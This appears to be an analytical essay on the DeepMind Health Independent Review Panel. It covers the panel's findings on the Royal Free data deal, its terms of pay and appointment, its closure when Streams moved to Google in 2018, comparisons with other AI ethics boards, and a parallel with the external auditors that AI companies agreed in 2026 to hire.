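The panel thought public engagement had improved most, but found that DeepMind still lacked a coherent plan for it, involved too few people from ethnic minorities and poorer communities, and failed to explain its relationship with Google. The panel also objected to DeepMind paying participants in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which are least useful to people short of cash.

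The panel was less exacting about security. DeepMind reported that it had limited repeated requests at login but only planned to do so elsewhere. It also said that it planned to wipe sensitive data from memory and that outside software was delaying the removal of an old encryption method. Directly beneath this, the panel wrote that DeepMind "has now dealt with these issues" and saw no need for another audit that year. The panel had described unfinished work as complete, though the remaining risks were probably small.

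DeepMind responded less fully to the panel's new recommendations. King named one change already made, the appointment of a full-time Information Governance Manager at the start of the year. He also said that DeepMind planned to share its ideas on the business model "once they're further ahead", widen its user testing and address diversity. On binding commitments, he pointed to the existing contracts with hospitals and promised to explore ways to make them clearer. He did not mention Google or Alphabet, although the panel had asked how DeepMind could keep its promises if its owner changed its mind. The news that the Streams team would move to Google came five months later.

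### The Linklaters audit

In 2017 the panel promised to return to the Royal Free deal once the ICO had finished. When it did, it summarised the ruling in a sentence, noted that the ICO agreed with Wainman that DeepMind was a processor, and reprinted part of DeepMind's apology. It did not reconsider the transfer.

As the second report went to press, the Royal Free published the Linklaters audit, which concluded that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) reports that the audit also recommended ending the 2016 memorandum, which DeepMind agreed was out of date. medConfidential objected that the auditors had excluded any historical review of the deal and that DeepMind still held records of more than a million past patients whom the app would never help.

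The panel added a note saying that the audit "agrees with our own legal advice". That was true of DeepMind's role as a processor, but the audit's reasoning on confidentiality was soon disputed. Linklaters had argued that a breach of confidence depends on whether the disclosure would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. In a letter to Denham that August, the National Data Guardian (2018) expressed "fundamental disagreement", saying the test should be what patients would reasonably expect. Caldicott pointed out that Linklaters relied heavily on a case about anonymised data, decided before the Human Rights Act took effect.

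Caldicott had no power to rule on the law, and the ICO closed the case in July 2019 with no outstanding concerns about the current use of data in Streams. The panel could not have foreseen her letter, but its members had read her earlier correspondence. They presented the audit as confirmation without mentioning that she had already rejected the direct care argument for testing.

### Pay, notice and appointments

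The second report also described new rules for the panel. Members would receive £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director of an NHS body, with more for the chair. They could keep the money or give it to charity, and they had to attend at least three of the four meetings each year.

Pay made members financially dependent on DeepMind for the first time. But the sum was small, and unpaid service favoured people whose employers would donate their time. The panel had considered asking a foundation to pay instead. It acknowledged that this would be more independent, but thought people might wonder why a third party should save DeepMind money.

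The rule on appointments is harder to defend. In 2017 the panel had written that if DeepMind paid its members, they would also need fixed terms and "more independent appointment". Members were to be paid, but their appointment became only slightly more independent. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members together, and Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, would make the final decision. This was an improvement on 2016, when he chose the members alone, but there was no sign of the open applications that Shah had suggested. The panel had also asked for three-year terms. Instead, members would serve for one year at first, with a suggested total of up to three, which might give those hoping to stay on a reason to soften their criticism.

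DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything members meant to publish outside the annual report, and a chance to respond. This gave it no veto, and fair-minded critics often offer a right of reply anyway. But the panel's main power was to embarrass the company in public, and the notice gave DeepMind time to prepare. The panel agreed to all of these terms. They made the panel easier to run but somewhat less independent, mainly because DeepMind kept control over who joined.

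The barrister David Lock, Maxine Mackintosh of OneHealthTech and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices replaced Bracken, Bromiley and Horton. Huppert stepped down as chair under the panel's term limit.

### The critics' predictions

Powles and Hodson had expected hand-picked members to criticise details and leave the fundamentals alone. They were right about the Royal Free deal. Neither report called for the partners to end the deal or delete the records of patients who would never return, and neither discussed the 2016 memorandum. The ICO, which was independent of DeepMind, judged the transfer much more harshly, though its conclusion was about the hospital's part in it. The business model chapter fits the prediction less well, because there the panel went beyond details and asked whether DeepMind's owner could cancel DeepMind's promises.

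They had also acknowledged that, at best, the panel might find out things that outsiders could not. First Base's tests and the disclosure that DeepMind had not decided how to make money both provided such information. But the revealing documents about the disputed deal came from freedom of information requests, a leak and the regulators, even though the panel had better access than any journalist.

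Critics' worst fear, that the panel would crowd out independent criticism, did not come true in these two years. The ICO and Caldicott continued their work, and the first report gave medConfidential and Quartz new material for criticism. But DeepMind kept using the panel as a credential. When the reviewers asked in 2018 how it met their principle of transparency, it gave their appointment as its first example.

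## The panel's closure and its use in arguments about AI oversight, 2018–2026

On 13 November, five months after the panel's second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and his colleagues wanted the app to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". The team would stay in London under King, and the hospitals would keep control of their patients' data.

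The post did not mention the panel. The *Financial Times* reported the same day, citing a person close to the situation, that the panel would close. In the article, which the trade association BIIA republished in *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data...*, a company spokesperson said that the panel was a structure for "DeepMind Health as a UK entity". The business would now be part of a global effort, so the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future". In June, King had called the panel an "innovative approach within tech companies" and said that its challenges made DeepMind better.

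### DeepMind's reason

The explanation is somewhat convincing. The Streams team was joining Google Health, a new unit in California led by David Feinberg, who had run a large American hospital group. The panel's nine members had been chosen largely for their knowledge of British healthcare and public life, so they were not an obvious choice to review products for hospitals in other countries.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could have continued to review the work in Britain, which was staying in London with the same hospitals and the same manager. The panel had also prepared for expansion abroad, writing in June that its 12 principles "are not UK exclusive, they should apply across the world". Google could have kept the principles and recruited reviewers in other countries. Instead, according to Medical Device Network, it announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing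 its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had done.

Mukherjee (2021), in *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech's quixotic health ambitions persist*, reported Feinberg's departure and the end of Google's unified global health division in August 2021, less than three years after DeepMind cited the global effort as its reason for closing the panel.

The timing of the panel's closure is harder to defend than the reason for it. Google was already dismantling the panel by April 2019, but the transfer took ten months, and Royal Free London replaced its DeepMind agreements with Google Health UK ones only in September. The panel could have used the transfer period to read the new contracts and compare them with DeepMind's earlier promises.

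Huppert had already stepped down, and the Financial Times called him the "former chair" without naming a successor. The panel seems not to have published a third annual report, in which case DeepMind's own answers of June 2018 were the only assessment made against the 12 principles. The three reviewers who joined that year had initial terms of one year and learned of the closure within months of their appointment.

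The new appointments make it less likely that DeepMind had long planned to close the panel. It would have had little reason to recruit members and agree to pay them if it expected to dismiss them by the winter. The appointments also make it less likely that the company closed the panel to punish it for the June report, since DeepMind had agreed to the new terms while the panel was preparing that report. Google's executives may have viewed the panel differently, though, and the June report had urged DeepMind to distance itself from them.

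### Was it a broken promise?

On the day of the announcement, Julia Powles wrote on Twitter, "This isn't transparency, it's trust demolition," in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. She said DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to connect people's identifiable health data to Google and had now announced that it would. She told the Financial Times that she had always considered the promise "meaningless without a contractual back-up and now we have proof".

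DeepMind's promise was narrower than her summary. It had said the data would never be linked or associated with Google "accounts, products or services", which could be read as allowing Google to run the app if it kept the records apart from, for example, its advertising systems. Powles called this reading "sleight of hand" in remarks to *The Guardian*, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. She had a point even on the narrow wording, because once Google ran Streams, the app was arguably a Google product, and it could not work without patients' records. The panel had anticipated this ambiguity when it asked DeepMind to define "connected".

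DeepMind replied that nothing important had changed. A spokesperson said in MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* that its contracts with the hospitals and their "restrictive rules on patient data" were still in force. Huppert agreed and was confident that Google would handle the data properly, because the data remained "under the strict control of the NHS hospitals".

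This was a fair answer to the fear that Google could now do as it liked with the records, but it left out the panel's concern, which was the commitments that went beyond the contracts. In June Huppert had wanted those commitments made binding so that they would still hold if Suleyman left. By November DeepMind had announced no such arrangement, and Huppert was relying on the hospitals' legal control instead. The panel was itself one of the voluntary commitments, and the company was able to cancel it.

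Observers quoted by Silicon UK objected instead that Google could now sell Streams around the world because of its work with the NHS, while the NHS gained nothing from the expansion. The panel's first principle required that patients and health services benefit from what a company learned from their data. In June, DeepMind had listed several ways to do this, including discounts and a share of revenue, but had not chosen one. After the panel closed, nobody was responsible for asking Google which it would choose.

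The June report was still useful to the critics. The Financial Times and TechCrunch quoted its warning about monopoly in their coverage of the transfer, and MIT Technology Review cited its advice on independence from Google, though it misdated the report to July. Because the panel had published its worries, journalists could contrast the takeover with advice from DeepMind's own reviewers. This is some evidence against Powles and Hodson's fear that the panel would leave less room for outside criticism.

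The government's reaction was more ambiguous. A member of the House of Lords asked what ministers had said to Google about the panel's abolition. Lord O'Shaughnessy replied for the health department on 6 December, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2018). He said the department would ask Google why it had halted the panel and "how they intend to replace this function". He also promised to work with the ICO and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to protect patients' privacy.

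O'Shaughnessy evidently thought the panel had been doing something worth replacing. He looked first to Google to replace it, although his own department could have asked the NHS to require outside review in its contracts. This is one way the panel could have displaced outside scrutiny, as Powles and Hodson feared. But he did not treat the panel as a substitute for regulators, and he had already raised the matter with DeepMind in person.

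### The *Wall Street Journal*'s account

Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* summarised an April 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report on the panel's last year. According to the summary, members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google had also discussed restructuring the panel in 2018.

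Two of these complaints fit the public record. The panel's recommendations had never been binding, and the panel had questioned DeepMind's independence in its second report. The complaint about access is more surprising, because Huppert had praised the panel's access in 2017 and DeepMind still called it "unrestricted" in June 2018. Perhaps the trouble began later, or concerned Google's plans for the business, which DeepMind's staff might not have known or been free to share. If members already had doubts about their access when they wrote the 2018 report, they should have told readers, because the panel's favourable findings depended on what it could see.

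The talk of restructuring suggests that someone at Google considered keeping the panel in another form, and that the reviewers and the company may have failed to agree on one. This complicates the idea that Google simply wanted to be rid of its reviewers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google quietly disbands another AI advisory board* overstates the *Journal*'s account by saying that the panel closed because of disagreements about how to govern itself. Disputes about the panel's terms may have made Google less willing to keep it, but DeepMind had already given the corporate move as the reason in November.

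Some press accounts also confused the panel's history. They presented the closure as new in April, giving the impression that Google had shut two oversight bodies in a month, but DeepMind had confirmed the end of this one five months earlier. Research Professional News had wrongly called the panel a response to concerns about the Royal Free data. This made it look like a concession that DeepMind withdrew once the pressure had eased, rather than an experiment it had chosen to run.

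### Google's 2019 council and other ethics boards

The other body was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), eight outsiders who were to advise the company on AI. Google employees campaigned against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Including a drone company executive also revived concerns about military work, according to South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board*. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it. A spokesperson said the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board", according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

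Engadget and Becker's Hospital Review presented the health panel's closure as Google dropping another AI board. The two cases support the claim that a company can end a voluntary board whenever it likes, but they have little else in common. ATEAC collapsed in a revolt over its membership before it had done any work. The health panel faced no comparable revolt, and it produced two reports and several technical reviews before Google's reorganisation led to its closure. ATEAC's collapse is a reason to choose members more carefully, but better appointments would not have saved the health panel.

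Research on the design of ethics boards has drawn on other cases. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses ATEAC and a board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, as failures. It does not mention the DeepMind Health panel, though it cites a committee of DeepMind staff that reviewed the release of AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure system.

| Board | Members | Who chose the first members | Could it bind the company? | Outcome |
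|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health panel | 9 | Suleyman | No | Closed when the business moved to Google |
| Google's ATEAC | 8 | Google | No | Closed after about a week |
| Axon's AI and policing board | 11 | Axon's board of directors | No | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | A special formation committee | Yes, on decisions about content | Still operating in 2023 |

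Schuett and colleagues distinguish internal boards, made up of a company's employees, from external boards, which are separate legal bodies under contract to the company. Internal boards can get information more easily, but senior managers can disband them at their discretion. External boards can have enforceable rights. DeepMind's panel had features of both. Its members were outsiders who could speak freely, but they had signed only a pledge, and the company could disband the panel as easily as an internal board.

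The panel's funding was another weak point. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage over a board, and prefer an arrangement like that of Meta's Oversight Board. Meta pays several years' funding into a trust in advance, and the trust funds the separate company that hires the board's members. DeepMind could easily have paid for several years in advance too, since its reviewers spent about £59,000 in their first year, compared with the Oversight Board's annual budget of $20 million.

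A trust could have kept the reviewers meeting and publishing after November 2018, but Google could still have refused to show them anything. To keep their access, they would have needed a contract that also bound whoever took over DeepMind Health. The NHS hospitals were best placed to insist on one, because Google needed new agreements from them. Powles and Hodson had proposed the same method for DeepMind's promises about data.

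Schuett and colleagues point out that even when a contract makes a board's decisions binding, a company can ignore them and accept the legal consequences. They also expect few companies to agree to a powerful board. This is the main problem with arguing that the panel's design was sound and needed only legal backing. Suleyman could offer reviewers free access and no secrecy agreements partly because their conclusions were not binding. Google might never have approved a panel that could block a product or survive a change of ownership.

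Board members without legal power can still protest publicly. In June 2022, nine of Axon's 11 board members resigned after the company announced, without consulting them, plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. Their departure effectively ended the board, but it showed the public that the company had ignored its advisers on a serious matter. DeepMind's reviewers had less opportunity to do this because the company closed their panel when resignations would have mattered most. The panel's best-known member also defended the transfer.

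### What happened to the outside remedies

The panel looks weak compared with an ideal regulator, but the actual regulators had mixed results. Caldicott could only give advice. The ICO went further than the panel by ruling against the Royal Free, but it fined nobody and imposed no undertaking on DeepMind.

In *Prismall v Google*, Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million patients. English law allows one person to represent a group whose members all have the same interest in a claim. To meet that condition, Prismall did not rely on what was in any individual's records, and sought damages on a basis that everyone could share. The court therefore had to ask whether even the patient with the weakest case could succeed, and for some patients the hospital might have held little more than a note of a brief visit. The High Court struck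 out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

The judgments did not establish that the Royal Free deal was lawful, and a patient with sensitive records might have had a stronger case suing alone. But few people would pay for a lawsuit when the award would probably be modest. A mass claim was the practical way to seek compensation for a transfer on this scale, and it failed because the patients' circumstances differed too much.

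The regulators and the courts also had narrower questions than the panel. The ICO examined whether the hospital had complied with data protection law, and the judges considered whether a group claim could proceed. Neither had to decide how DeepMind would make money from the NHS or whether Alphabet could cancel its promises. The panel asked about both in public but had no means of getting an answer. Google's takeover five months later showed that the second question was worth asking.

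### The auditors of 2026

The same problems of selection, access and permanence now arise on a much larger scale. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are acting on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. The parallel with DeepMind's panel is an inference, not part of the Reuters report.

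The companies will hire their own auditors, just as Suleyman chose his own reviewers. Auditors may be more dependent on their clients, because an audit firm usually wants to keep its contract, whereas DeepMind's first reviewers were unpaid and had careers elsewhere. But a professional firm can put far more staff and technical skill into the work than nine people meeting four times a year. The companies must hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so they may choose them before anyone knows exactly what a good audit should cover.

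What overseers can see and publish will probably matter more than who pays them. The panel could read unredacted contracts, and its members could talk to the press. Auditors normally work under confidentiality and report to the client. If the new auditors work that way, they may find more than the panel did, but the public will learn less. They would also lack the panel's power to embarrass a company, which was the source of its influence.

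The accord may be somewhat harder to abandon than the panel was. DeepMind could close its panel without breaking an agreement with anyone else, while a company that dismissed its auditor and hired no replacement would break a commitment to the White House. That could damage the company politically, at least while the administration cares about the accord. But the commitments are voluntary, and a later administration might not mind if a company dropped them.
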